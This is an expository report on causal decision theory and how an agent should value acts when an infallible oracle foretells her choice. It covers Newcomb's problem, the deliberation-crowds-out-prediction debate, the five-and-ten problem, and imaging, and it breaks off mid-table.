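# Foreknowledge of one's own actions in causal decision theory

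## Causal decision theory and foreknowledge

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should choose the act with the best expected causal results. Philosophers developed CDT from the 1970s on as a rival to theories that judge an act by the outcomes it is evidence for, whether or not it causes them. An agent who follows CDT usually does not know what she will do before she chooses. This report considers the unusual case in which she learns for certain, before choosing, which act she will perform.

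Suppose a woman may open one of three closed boxes. She believes that one holds $100 and the other two are empty, but she has no idea which is which. An oracle that never errs then tells her that she will open box 1 and find it empty. The other boxes are unlocked, and she seems to have every reason to open one of them instead, since box 1 is worthless to her and either of the others might hold the money. But if she did, the oracle would be wrong, and by hypothesis it never is. Perhaps she opens box 1 anyway, against her own interest, or perhaps no oracle could truthfully have told her this.

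Randall Reams took the second way out in a post on the online forum LessWrong on 22 March 2025, and called the claim the "Principle of Satisfying Foreknowledge". The foreseen act is the one the agent is certain she will perform, and a deviation is any other act open to her. Reams's principle is the strict requirement that, given the foreknowledge, every deviation has lower expected utility than the foreseen act. A weaker requirement is that no deviation has higher expected utility than the foreseen act. The weak version allows ties and is easier to defend, because an agent who would gain nothing by deviating has no reason to deviate.

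The post consists of a derivation a few lines long and three scenarios with boxes. Reams was unsure whether the principle had any use outside fiction about precognition, and it is not an established theorem. The question behind it is still serious, and older work that philosophers and game theorists did for other purposes provides much of what is needed to answer it.

### How the theory values an act

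A decision is described by the agent's options, which are the acts open to her, and the outcomes each option might lead to. Utilities are numbers that measure how much she wants each outcome. Credences are her degrees of belief, written as probabilities, about how the world might be. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Decision theories differ mainly in which probabilities they use as weights.

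Choosing the wrong probabilities can lead to bad decisions even in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed conditions, when studying affects which one occurs.

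Lewis, in *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), offered a version of the theory that avoids this mistake by weighing hypotheses about what depends on what. Such a hypothesis (Lewis's term is "dependency hypothesis") is a maximally specific claim about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. The expected utility of an act is then

U(a) = Σ_K C(K) · u(a, K)

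Here a is one of the available acts, and K is a causal hypothesis, of which exactly one is true. C(K) is the agent's credence in K at the time of choice. u(a, K) is her utility for doing a when K is true, averaged over the chances if K leaves the result partly to chance. Σ_K means that the products for every K are added together. CDT recommends an act that maximizes U(a).

For the student, suppose three hypotheses exhaust the matter: she will pass whether or not she studies, she will pass only if she studies, and she will fail either way. Give them credences of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Let passing be worth 10 and let the effort of studying cost 1. Then

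U(study) = 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 + 0.2 × (−1) = 7

U(not study) = 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 3

and she should study. The numbers are invented, but they bring out the feature of the formula on which most of what follows depends. The weights C(K) are the same in both lines. Choosing an act does not alter which causal hypothesis is true, so CDT does not let the choice alter the weights.

Reams's post uses an older form of the theory, which adds up over outcomes rather than causal hypotheses and weights each outcome by the probability that it would result if the agent did the act. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the two forms agree when it is determinate what each act would lead to and the description of an outcome covers everything the agent cares about. The boxes meet both conditions, since their contents are already in place. Coin tosses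 may not meet the first. Someone might hold that there is no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed, so that "I would win" and "I would lose" are both false. The older formula then gives each of them probability zero, so the bet has a value of zero and the theory permits the agent to pay $100 for a chance of winning $1. Lewis's form avoids this result because his hypotheses need only fix what the chances would be.

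### Newcomb's problem and the evidential rival

CDT grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised. Nozick (1969) first published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices has already predicted hers. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both. She knows all this.

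| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nothing she does now can affect what is in the opaque box, so there are two causal hypotheses: the box is full, or it is empty. Let p be her credence that it is full, and let utility equal dollars. Then taking one box has an expected utility of 1,000,000 × p, and taking both has an expected utility of 1,000,000 × p + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is, so CDT recommends it.

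Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Its formula looks nearly the same:

V(a) = Σ_K C(K | a) · u(a, K)

EDT differs only in replacing C(K) with C(K | a), the agent's credence in K on the supposition that she does a. The weights now vary with the act, because an act can be evidence about things it does not cause. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, calculates the values for a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is strong evidence that the million is not there, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. Under EDT, the agent should therefore take one box.

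Lewis called this "an irrational policy of managing the news", since the agent would give up $1,000 for better evidence about a box whose contents she cannot change. Evidentialists answer that people who manage the news get the million. Causalists tend to accept that and say that the problem is set up to reward irrationality. Price quotes Lewis as calling the debate "hopelessly deadlocked", but we can discuss foreknowledge without settling it.

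In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the predictor is certain to be right. Some philosophers think the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand, so even a causalist should take one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Howard Sobel, rejects this because an agent who takes one box is sure to get the million but would still have done better by $1,000 if she had taken both. So CDT advises her to take both boxes even when she is certain she will take one. CDT can therefore recommend an act that an agent is certain she will not perform, even if no oracle has told her what she will do.

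### What counts as foreknowledge

Gallow's *Decision and Foreknowledge* discusses the problems that knowledge of the future poses for CDT. In his sense, a person has foreknowledge of a fact when the fact is at least partly about the future and the future events in question cause her belief in it, so that causation runs backwards in time. Ordinary knowledge of the future, such as his knowledge that it will snow in Toronto next winter or that he will make mapo tofu for dinner, is not foreknowledge in this sense.

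Gallow calls any source of such foreknowledge "the oracle". It might be a time traveller, a crystal ball, a demon, a dream, or someone whose eyes detect faster-than-light particles. Whatever the mechanism, the oracle's reports are generally about future events, are caused by those events, and are generally accurate. The agent can therefore treat them as she would treat an ordinary person's testimony about what happened yesterday. The cases are worth studying even if nobody believes that oracles exist, because an agent could rationally take seriously the possibility that she has met one.

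In ordinary prediction, by contrast, a forecaster infers what will happen from present evidence. If the forecast comes true, that is because the evidence and the event share past causes. The being in Newcomb's problem is a predictor of this kind. The agent trusts it because of its record, and nothing in Nozick's description suggests that it sees the choice itself. If the being had instead filled the opaque box according to what an oracle foresaw, the agent's choice would be one of the causes of the box's contents. Taking one box would then cause the million to be there, so CDT would recommend taking one box.

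A lucky guess is not foreknowledge. Someone who feels sure, for no good reason, that she will open box 1, and then does open it, had a true belief about her future but did not know it. Still, a sufficiently confident guess puts an agent who follows CDT in much the same position as an oracle's report. If she is certain that she will open box 1, and on that assumption box 2 looks better, she will open box 2, and her guess will turn out false. The causal origin of foreknowledge explains how an agent could be entitled to her certainty, but the certainty itself and the way she chooses constrain what she can be certain of.

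Foreknowledge also differs from intention, which is how people usually know what they are about to do. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, compares predicting that one will lose a match with deciding to throw it. Both leave a person with the view that she will lose. To reach the prediction, she asks whether she will lose and answers from evidence, such as evidence that her opponent is better. To reach the decision, she asks whether to lose and weighs the considerations for and against losing. An oracle's report about one's own act is unusually strong evidence, so it bears on the first question. The woman with the boxes has learned that she will open box 1, but she has not thereby decided to open it, and she will not open it intentionally unless she does.

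In CDT, the agent first updates her credences C on everything she has learned, including the oracle's report, and then calculates U(a) from the updated credences. In one of Gallow's cases, someone may pay $50 for a bet that returns $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Without further information, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25, so she should take it. If the oracle then tells her that the coin will land tails, her credence in tails goes to 1, the bet is worth −$50, and she should decline. This calculation assumes that the causal hypotheses specify how the coin actually lands, and that her betting makes no difference to it. If they specified only its 50 per cent chance of heads, and one averaged the payoffs by that chance, the bet would still be worth $25, and under CDT she should take a bet that she knows she will lose. Gallow takes this as a reason to hold fixed whatever does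 not causally depend on the choice.

The report about the coin leaves the agent's choice open, since the oracle has not said whether she will bet. A report about her own act is harder to handle. If the oracle reports that she will open box 1, her credence that she will do so goes to 1, but the formula still requires values for boxes 2 and 3, which she is now certain she will not open. Causal decision theorists get those values by imaging, which revises her credences to fit what would be the case if she did the act, rather than conditioning them on the news that she does it. The case is harder for EDT because the usual definition of C(K | a) divides by the agent's credence in a, which is now zero for opening box 2 or box 3.

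Gallow also assumes, and supposes that the agent assumes, that there is a single settled future, meaning that facts about what will happen are as fixed and determinate as facts about what has happened. If time branched, or if the future could change, it would be less clear what foreknowledge was knowledge of. The assumption rules out a familiar version of the box story, in which the woman hears that she will open box 1, opens box 2 instead, and so changes the future. If she opens box 2, she was always going to open it, and any report from the oracle that she would open box 1 was false when the oracle gave it.

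Gallow argues that a known choice need not be inevitable, so the woman's choice can still make a difference even if the future is settled. Suppose an oracle tells the student that she will pass her exam. If she stops studying because of this, she repeats her earlier mistake. The oracle did not say that she would pass whatever she did, and she may be going to pass because she will study. Similarly, the woman can still open box 2 even if she knows that she will open box 1. If she follows CDT and leaves box 2 shut, she does so because she expects no more from opening it than from opening box 1.

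## Whether one can be certain of an act while still deciding on it

The woman with the boxes was certain that she would open box 1, yet she compared it with boxes 2 and 3 as though she could still choose. Some philosophers deny that anyone can do both. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, holds that a person cannot work out what to do, treating the matter as under her control, and at the same time predict what she will do. If he is right, the woman cannot deliberate while she believes the oracle, and no agent ever foreknows an act that she still has to choose.

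Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), compares this view with Kant's idea that one can see an action either as a natural event with causes or as a free choice. The modern view is narrower, since it restricts only the person deliberating and only the choice she is making now. Other people may predict what she will do, and on most versions she may predict her own choices next week. Rabinowicz distinguishes two forms of it:

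- Weak thesis: a person making a choice does not give probability 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among.
- Strong thesis: she gives those options no probabilities at all.

The weak thesis is enough to rule out the case studied here, because foreknowledge of an act brings a credence of 1 in that act and 0 in every deviation. Refuting the strong thesis would not save the case, since it might be possible for a diner to be 70 per cent confident of ordering red wine while she makes up her mind, but not to be certain of it. Most of the debate concerns the strong thesis, so it matters how far each argument and reply also applies to certainty.

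Levi calls Rabinowicz's weak thesis false, though he admits that his counterexample is trivial. A diner choosing between red and white may be sure that she will order exactly one of them, and so she gives probability 1 to a claim about her own choice. Levi also separates probability 1 from absolute certainty. In an endless series of fair coin tosses, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1, but it could still fail to. His own weak thesis requires only that every option be a "serious possibility", meaning that nothing the agent fully believes rules it out. An option with probability 0 can still be a serious possibility. So the woman could give probability 1 to opening box 1 without breaking Levi's weak thesis, provided she did not fully believe that she would open it. But then she would not have foreknowledge, since someone who knows that she will open box 1 treats the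 matter as settled.

### The argument from bets

Wolfgang Spohn (1977) and Levi based their arguments for the strong thesis on the connection between credences and bets. A person's betting rate for an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it, divided by the bet's prize. If that price is $90 for a bet that pays $200 if it rains, her betting rate for rain is 0.45, which on the usual view is also her credence in rain.

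Spohn claims that this measure fails for one's own acts. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red, and the difference is worth $4 to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. She accepts, because she can order red and gain $5, which more than makes up for the wine. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, ordering red would gain her only $2, so she refuses and orders white. The price is two thirds of the prize in both bets, whose figures come from Rabinowicz's reconstruction of the argument. If she bet according to her credence that she would order red, she would accept both bets when it was above two thirds and refuse both when it was below. She accepts one and refuses the other, so no credence explains her choices.

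Levi considers a bet on the option that the agent already prefers. The diner would pay up to the full prize for a bet that she will order white, because she can order white and win. Her betting rate for white is therefore 1. If this is also her credence, she is certain that she will order white, and by the weak thesis red is no longer one of her options. The same would happen in every choice, leaving only the options that a rational agent may choose, so the principles of rational choice would never exclude anything. Levi wants principles that sometimes do, so he forbids credences that have this result, though he does not claim that they are incoherent in themselves.

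Rabinowicz objected that the diner might be wary of buying the bet if she had any doubt that she would order white afterwards. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be ready to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he is unsure that he will swerve. Levi answers that the diner chooses the bet and the wine together, as a single option, so such doubt cannot arise. Levi seems to be right, and Rabinowicz concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but he concludes that an agent can have a credence without a corresponding betting rate. A bet on one's own act is a new reason to perform it, so offering the bet changes the probability it was meant to measure.

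Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives an example of the same effect that involves no choice. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would be much less confident, because he would lie awake worrying. But he could still have had a credence about falling asleep before anyone mentioned the money. James Joyce had replied to Levi in a similar way in 2002. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his reply that Levi's argument does not show that credences in one's own acts are incoherent, "only that they are difficult to measure".

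Rabinowicz describes an arrangement that would measure an agent's credence in her own act. She commits herself to a bet on the act at a stated price, without any idea whether she will have to buy it or sell it. Suppose that the prize is $200 and her credence is 0.45. At a price of $90, buying and selling both have an expected value of zero. She would lose $10 on average by buying at $100 or by selling at $80. If she guards against the worse case, she will accept only at $90, which reveals her credence. The commitment gives her no motive to perform the act or avoid it, since she does not know which side of the bet she will be on. The method would also work if she were certain of the act, when the only acceptable price would be the whole prize. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so the arrangement has little practical use, but it shows that a credence in one's own act can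 have some connection with betting.

Even if the betting arguments succeeded, they would not support the weak thesis. On Rabinowicz's reconstruction, Spohn has to assume that the diner is certain she will act rationally, since otherwise she might buy the first bet and then fail to order the red. But if she is certain of that and can work out what it is rational to order, she is certain what she will order, which the weak thesis rules out. Levi simply takes the weak thesis as a premise.

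Levi accepts it because he doesn't count an act as an option if the agent is certain that she will not perform it. He says such an act is not "feasible" for her, even if she believes that she could perform it and would prefer to. Hájek replies that someone who is certain of choosing the red wine is still able to choose the white. The principles of choice are still useful too, because they can confirm that the red is better. CDT needs options in this sense, since it has to assign a value to opening box 2 however sure the woman is that she won't open it. Levi can reserve the word "option" for acts that the agent has not ruled out, but opening box 2 might still be better for her than what she is about to do.

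### Whether such credences have any use

Spohn also argued, more simply, that people choose the act they like best, whatever its probability. He concluded that credences about one's own acts play no part in choosing and that it makes no sense to attribute them to anyone. The formula for U(a) seems to support him, since it contains credences about causal hypotheses but no term for the probability of a. Joyce partly agrees, since he thinks "I am likely to do this, so I should do it" is always bad reasoning.

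Rabinowicz replies that Spohn would have to show that these credences do harm. A diner may have had good evidence this morning that she would probably order red tonight. Opening the menu gives her no evidence against that opinion, so she has no obvious reason to give it up. It may even save her some trouble, because there is little point in thinking hard about an option that looks unattractive and that she will very probably not take.

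Hájek points out that CDT itself seems to need these credences when an act is evidence about the causal hypotheses. Newcomb's problem shows how. Suppose that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and that her credence that she will take one box is 0.7. Her credence that the opaque box is full should then be

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696

If she becomes certain that she will take both boxes, it falls to 0.01. Taking both is better by $1,000 in either case, but in other problems such a shift changes which act is best. So the probability of an act can affect a decision by changing the weights C(K), even though the formula doesn't include that probability.

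One can also run the calculation backwards and recover the 0.7 from the 0.696. So if an agent is not permitted a credence about her choice, she is not permitted one about the box either. Hájek objects to the strong thesis because its ban spreads in this way. Suppose a man is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On the strong thesis, he could have no opinion while deliberating about how likely she is to worry. Levi is willing to accept consequences of this sort. He says that Newcomb's problem, as usually described, is not a proper decision problem, and that his view is incompatible with both CDT and the evidential theory of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Defenders of CDT therefore cannot adopt the strong thesis to avoid the puzzle about foreknowledge, since on Levi's own account they would have to give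 up CDT too.

### Joyce on self-fulfilling beliefs

Joyce thinks that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions help cause her acts but do nothing to justify them. Liu and Price set out his view at length. Joyce distinguishes an act from the decision to perform it. An agent who sees an act as under her control is certain that she will perform it if she decides to and will not if she decides against it. Her evidence about the act therefore comes through her evidence about her decision. Beliefs about decisions are unusual because they make themselves true under the right conditions. For Joyce, an agent's intention to order white wine consists partly in her belief that she has decided to order it, and the intention leads her to order it.

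In Joyce's model, a diner choosing between two wines at first finds them equally attractive and is equally confident of deciding on each. As the white comes to look better, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it, and once she is certain, she has decided. Growing more confident of something because it looks attractive is normally wishful thinking, but according to Joyce, each rise in the diner's confidence provides evidence in its own favour, because the belief helps to bring about what she believes. He concludes that deliberation "mandates" prediction. When more than one belief would be self-fulfilling, the agent must also choose among them.

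In Joyce's model, an agent becomes certain of her act at the end of deliberation, whereas the woman is certain from the start that she will choose box 1, because of the oracle's report. Her act causes the report and the report causes her belief, so the belief may be true without having helped cause the act. If box 2 looks better to her once she has heard the report, Joyce's model implies that she will become less confident that she will decide on box 1.

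In 2007 Joyce added that a free agent, while deliberating, need not base her beliefs about her present acts on the evidence she already has about them. The woman could then disregard what the oracle told her about her choice. Liu and Price doubt that self-fulfilment can explain this permission. They imagine a coin with "The result is Heads" written on one side and "The result is Tails" on the other. Whichever sentence lands face up is true because it landed that way, yet someone could have had good evidence beforehand about how the coin would land. They also think that Joyce and Levi disagree mainly about words. Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Levi does not, but both deny that ordinary evidence settles what a deliberating agent should think about her choice.

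### The argument from transparency

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) offer their own explanation, which starts from an observation by the philosopher Richard Moran. (The title plays on Hájek's acronym for the view he attacks, "Deliberation Annihilates Reflexive Credences".) If a woman asks herself whether she believes it is raining, she normally looks out of the window rather than examining her own mind. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her belief to a question about the weather. She would use a different method if the question were about somebody else's belief, or about what she believed yesterday. Moran thinks the same is true of action. When a person asks herself what she is going to do now, she normally answers by deciding what to do.

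In Liu and Price's example, the owner of a guesthouse asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question with a decision and the second with a prediction. If she instead asks whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order toast this morning, then according to Liu and Price the second question just repeats the first, because he can answer it only by making up his mind. They do not attribute this to limited attention. If his phone could forecast his order, the forecast would not count as his own opinion, since the phone takes no responsibility for what he orders.

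Liu and Price also answer one of Hájek's main complaints, that credences should not vanish when deliberation begins and reappear when it ends without any new evidence. They describe a detective who was 75 per cent confident that the butler did it and is now thinking over a new clue. Until she has finished, it would be misleading to report her credence as 75 per cent, and no other figure can replace it. They regard deliberation as another process of revising one's opinions, with a similar gap in credence while it is under way.

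Some philosophers make the related claim that nobody can see herself as an agent and as an object of prediction at once, just as nobody can see the duck-rabbit drawing as a duck and as a rabbit at once. Hájek had already answered that a person can have a credence without attending to it or even being aware of it. Liu and Price accept that an agent might keep a record of what she believed before she began to deliberate, but they deny that this record functions as a credence normally does while she deliberates.

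It is still disputed whether the agent may use such an opinion, and Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek's attack does not settle the question. She takes the view he attacks to be about what a deliberating agent may rationally take into account, including evidence about what she is likely to do. She says Hájek is right that some arguments for the view are faulty, but that he misses its most plausible version, the best argument for it, and the reason anyone would believe it. White, in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020), finds that the arguments against self-prediction do not justify a blanket ban on using it in deliberation, though he does argue for a particular limit.

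Banning the use of such foreknowledge in deliberation would change CDT considerably, because the theory requires the agent to update on everything she learns before she compares her options. The woman would have to believe the oracle about what is in box 1 while ignoring the part of the same report that concerns her. The toast example does not seem strong enough to support such a ban. If a reliable oracle tells the guest that he will order toast, he can say at once that he expects to order it, and he still has to give his order. Liu and Price could reply that he has answered as an observer of himself and must set the answer aside when he turns to the menu, but it is not obvious that he must.

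### Certain outcomes that depend on a decision

Hieronymi argues that a person can decide on an act without forgetting or suspending her prediction that she will do it, though she accepts that predicting an act is never the same as deciding on it. In her view, an outcome makes deliberation pointless by being "impervious", meaning that nothing the person decides will affect it. Someone may have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming a terminal illness. If no decision of hers can alter that chance, the outcome is impervious even though it is uncertain, and she has nothing to decide about it. Another person may be certain that she will take a job because she is certain that she will decide to take it. That outcome still depends on her decision, so it would be silly for her to sit back and wait for it to happen.

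Someone who is deciding can regard the future as open without having any real doubt about what they will decide. Hieronymi accepts that a decision answers a question to which one could say yes or no, and that the future has to be open in that sense. But this requires only that the outcome depend on the decision, so it does not rule out certainty about the outcome. People can likewise settle whether twice two is four without seriously entertaining the possibility that it isn't.

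A more difficult objection is that the person who is certain of taking the job has in effect already decided, so her certainty comes from the decision. Hieronymi replies with a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. A woman's close friend is confident that she will adopt a child, and the woman trusts her friend and believes it. But the decision is complicated and momentous, and she does not yet see the reasons as her friend expects her to. She has predicted what she will do but has not yet decided to do it. As she gradually comes to see the reasons, she need not suspend her belief in the prediction. If anything, she will be more impressed by how well her friend knows her.

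In a more fanciful case, a man who struggles to keep up his morning walk pays a team of neuroscientists to ensure, using a chip in his brain, that at 7:30 every day he decides to go. One cold morning he loses his resolve before 7:30 and decides to stay on the couch, but he is still confident that the scientists will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks that he might as well go, and he goes. Hieronymi sees no reason to think he lost this confidence when he decided to go.

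The friend's testimony is the better model for an oracle. The friend only foresees the woman's decision and does nothing to produce it, whereas one might wonder whether the man's decision in the neuroscientists' case is fully his own. The friend's word is also the kind of evidence that Liu and Price think deliberation excludes. Nothing in the case requires the woman to set it aside whenever she weighs the reasons for adopting, though they could insist that she does. So Hieronymi gives good grounds for rejecting the weak thesis. Both examples are what she calls happy cases, in which people foresee themselves doing what they would have themselves do. In unhappy cases, a person's evidence indicates that she will do one thing, while her reasons favor another. A weak-willed person may foresee a choice that she thinks is bad and then make it, but an agent who always follows CDT does not choose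 that way.

There remains the old worry that whatever the oracle knows must happen, so the woman cannot do anything else. The word "must" is ambiguous here:

1. Necessarily, if someone knows that she will open box 1, she will open it.
2. If someone knows that she will open box 1, she will open it necessarily.

With Kp for "someone knows that p" and □ for "necessarily", the first claim is □(Kp → p) and the second is Kp → □p. The first is true because nobody can know a falsehood. It rules out someone knowing that she will open box 1 if she will not open it. The second would mean that if someone knows she will open box 1, she could not open another box instead. This does not follow from the first. Suppose a bystander watches her open box 1 and so knows that she is opening it. He cannot know this unless she is opening it, but his watching does not stop her from opening box 2. If she had opened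 box 2, he would have known that instead.

The oracle learns of the act earlier than the bystander does, but its report is an effect of the act. The report's timing therefore gives no independent reason to think that the woman could not have acted otherwise, even if a fatalist adds that nobody can alter a report already in the past. To find out whether she has any reason to open box 2, she needs to know what to expect from opening it, even though she is certain that she will not.

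## How to value the acts one is certain not to perform

Before the woman with the boxes can tell whether opening box 2 would be better for her, she has to put a value on opening it, even though her credence that she will open it is 0. EDT in its standard form cannot supply that value, because it defines C(K | a) by the ratio formula:

C(K | a) = C(K and a) / C(a)

Let a be the act of opening box 2, and let K be the hypothesis that box 2 holds the money. Her credence in a is 0, so her credence in K and a together is also 0. The fraction for her credence in K given a is therefore 0/0, which is undefined. EDT still values opening box 1 at $0, but it assigns no value to opening box 2, so the two acts can't be compared.

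Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023) notes that some treatments of conditional probability extend the definition to this case. One way to do so is to start with a small doubt and let it shrink. Suppose the woman is 99.9 per cent sure of the oracle's report that she will open box 1 and find it empty. If she opens box 2, the report was false. If she thinks a false report carries no information about where the money is, her credence that it is in box 2, given that she opens box 2, is one third, and opening box 2 is worth $33.33. This figure stays the same however small the doubt becomes, so she might keep it when the doubt reaches zero. But if she thinks the oracle could be wrong only about her choice, and never about what is in box 1, opening box 2 is worth $50. Once she is certain that the report is true, her credences no longer determine which kind of mistake a false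 report would have been, so an evidentialist has to specify that separately.

CDT's formula does not divide by the probability of an act. It does use the agent's opinions about what would happen if she performed the act, and these depend in large part on what "if" means.

### The five-and-ten problem

The material conditional used in logic textbooks makes "if p, then q" true whenever p is false. The woman is certain that she will not open box 2, so on this reading she must also be certain that if she opens it she gets $100, that if she opens it she gets nothing, and that if she opens it she gets a million dollars. The older form of CDT would then give each of these outcomes a weight of 1 and value opening box 2 at $1,000,100, and at more with every further outcome she thought of.

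Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss a subtler case, the five-and-ten problem, in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent is a program with access to its own code, and it searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

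Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose the program can prove P. Then it will take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of P is true. It will not take the $10, so the second half is also true, because a material conditional with a false first part is always true. P is therefore true if the program can prove it. The program can follow this argument too, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove this can also prove P. So a program that searches for long enough can find the proof, and it then takes the $5.

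P is true, since the program never takes the $10. The program's mistake is to treat P as a reason to leave the $10 behind. Given that it takes the $5, deviating to the $10 appears to be worth less, so taking the $5 seems to satisfy even the strict requirement. If material conditionals could set the values of deviations, the requirement would rule out almost nothing.

Stalnaker's analysis of "if she did this, that would happen" avoids the trouble in the woman's case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, the conditional is true if its second part is true in the nearest possible world in which its first part is true. The woman will not open box 2, but her opening it involves no contradiction, so there are possible worlds in which she does, and in the nearest of them the money is wherever it actually is. The program's case is harder, because the analysis also makes a conditional true if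 its first part is true in no possible world. The program's choice follows from its code by mathematics alone, so there is arguably no possible world in which this very program takes the $10, and P would then be true again.

### Imaging and intervention

Conditioning on an act discards the worlds in which the agent does not perform it and scales up her credences in the rest. If her credence in the act is 0, no credence is left to scale up. Imaging instead takes the credence in each world where she does not perform the act and transfers it to the world or worlds that would have resulted if she had. Fusco illustrates the difference with watches. Learning that one owns a Rolex rather than a Timex is evidence that one is rich, since mostly rich people buy Rolexes, but bringing it about that one owns a Rolex makes one poorer.

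Gallow writes the causal expected utility of an act as a product of three things:

U(a) = Σ_w C(w) · Σ_v would_a(w, v) · D(v)

Here w and v are possible worlds, C(w) is the agent's credence in w, and D(v) is how much she wants v to be actual. The term would_a(w, v) is the probability, if w is the actual world, that v would result from her doing a. These probabilities form a matrix with one entry for every pair of worlds.

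The woman with the boxes can value opening box 2 by considering just four worlds. She knows that the money is in box 2 or box 3, and in each case she may open box 1 or box 2. Each row of the matrix represents a way things might actually be, and the columns show what would happen if she opened box 2.

| If actually... | Money in 2, opens 1 | Money in 2, opens 2 | Money in 3, opens 1 | Money in 3, opens 2 |
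|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in 2, opens 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Money in 2, opens 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Money in 3, opens 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Money in 3, opens 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the oracle's report, her credences in the four worlds, in the same order, are ½, 0, ½ and 0. The matrix moves each half to a world in which she opens box 2 and the money stays where it is, which gives 0, ½, 0 and ½. The worlds are worth $0, $100, $0 and $0 to her, so

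U(open box 2) = ½ × $100 + ½ × $0 = $50

By the same reasoning, opening box 3 is worth $50, while opening box 1 is worth $0. She has assigned a value to an act she gives zero credence, and both deviations are better than the act she is certain she will perform.

Causal models offer another way to get these values. A model consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each variable given its direct causes. An intervention on the act cuts every arrow leading into it, sets it to the chosen value, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. No step divides by the probability of the act. Huber shows in *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning* that in models without causal loops, the probabilities after an intervention are imaging probabilities. An oracle can create a loop, because the woman's act causes the report and the report may influence her act. The intervention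 removes this loop by cutting the arrow from the report to the act.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argue that the two sides in the debate over Newcomb's problem are often talking past each other. They distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. An evidentialist might hope to value opening box 2 by conditioning on the woman's intervening to open it. But if she is certain that she will not open box 2, she is also certain that she will not intervene to open it, so the ratio formula again divides by zero. It is also not obvious that every choice is an intervention. The blog post *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* points out that "intervening" is a technical term, and that a person can have a genuine choice without being able to intervene in the required sense.

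### What to keep fixed

The matrix for the boxes assumes that the money would have been in the same place if the woman had opened box 2, because her choice of box cannot move the money. Someone who instead held fixed the oracle's prediction that she would find the box empty might conclude that box 2 would have been empty if she had opened it. Opening box 2 would then be worth nothing, and she would have no reason to prefer it. But this wrongly makes the location of the money depend on her choice.

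She might also wonder what the oracle would have said if she had opened box 2. She cannot consistently suppose that she opens it while holding fixed both what the oracle said and its reliability. Either the oracle would have said that she would open box 2, or it would have been mistaken. She does not have to decide which, since box 2 is worth $50 to her either way.

Gallow points out that when an oracle is involved, an agent cannot simply keep the report fixed on the grounds that people usually keep the past fixed when they ask what would have happened if they had acted differently. The report is part of the causal past of her choice, since it may influence what she does. But her choice is also one of the causes of the report. The choice is therefore part of its own causal past, so she cannot suppose that she chooses differently and keep all of that past fixed. Gallow proposes that she imagine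 making the choice in a way that does not depend on what came before, and then work out what else would have changed.

Gallow turns this into a principle called Causal Independence, on which a claim whose truth does not causally depend on the agent's choice would have the same truth value whatever she chose. In the notation above, would_a(w, v) is zero for every world v that differs from w on such a claim. Under this principle, the money would be in the same place whatever she chose, but the oracle's report could differ.

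The case he calls Foreknown Loss shows why CDT needs a principle of this kind. An agent can bet on a coin that an oracle has said will land tails, gaining $100 on heads or losing $50 on tails. The table gives the value of betting in each world under three ways of filling in the matrix. Declining is worth $0 in every world under all three.

| | Heads, bets | Heads, declines | Tails, bets | Tails, declines |
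|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chances only | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Chances with Strong Centering | $100 | $25 | −$50 | $25 |
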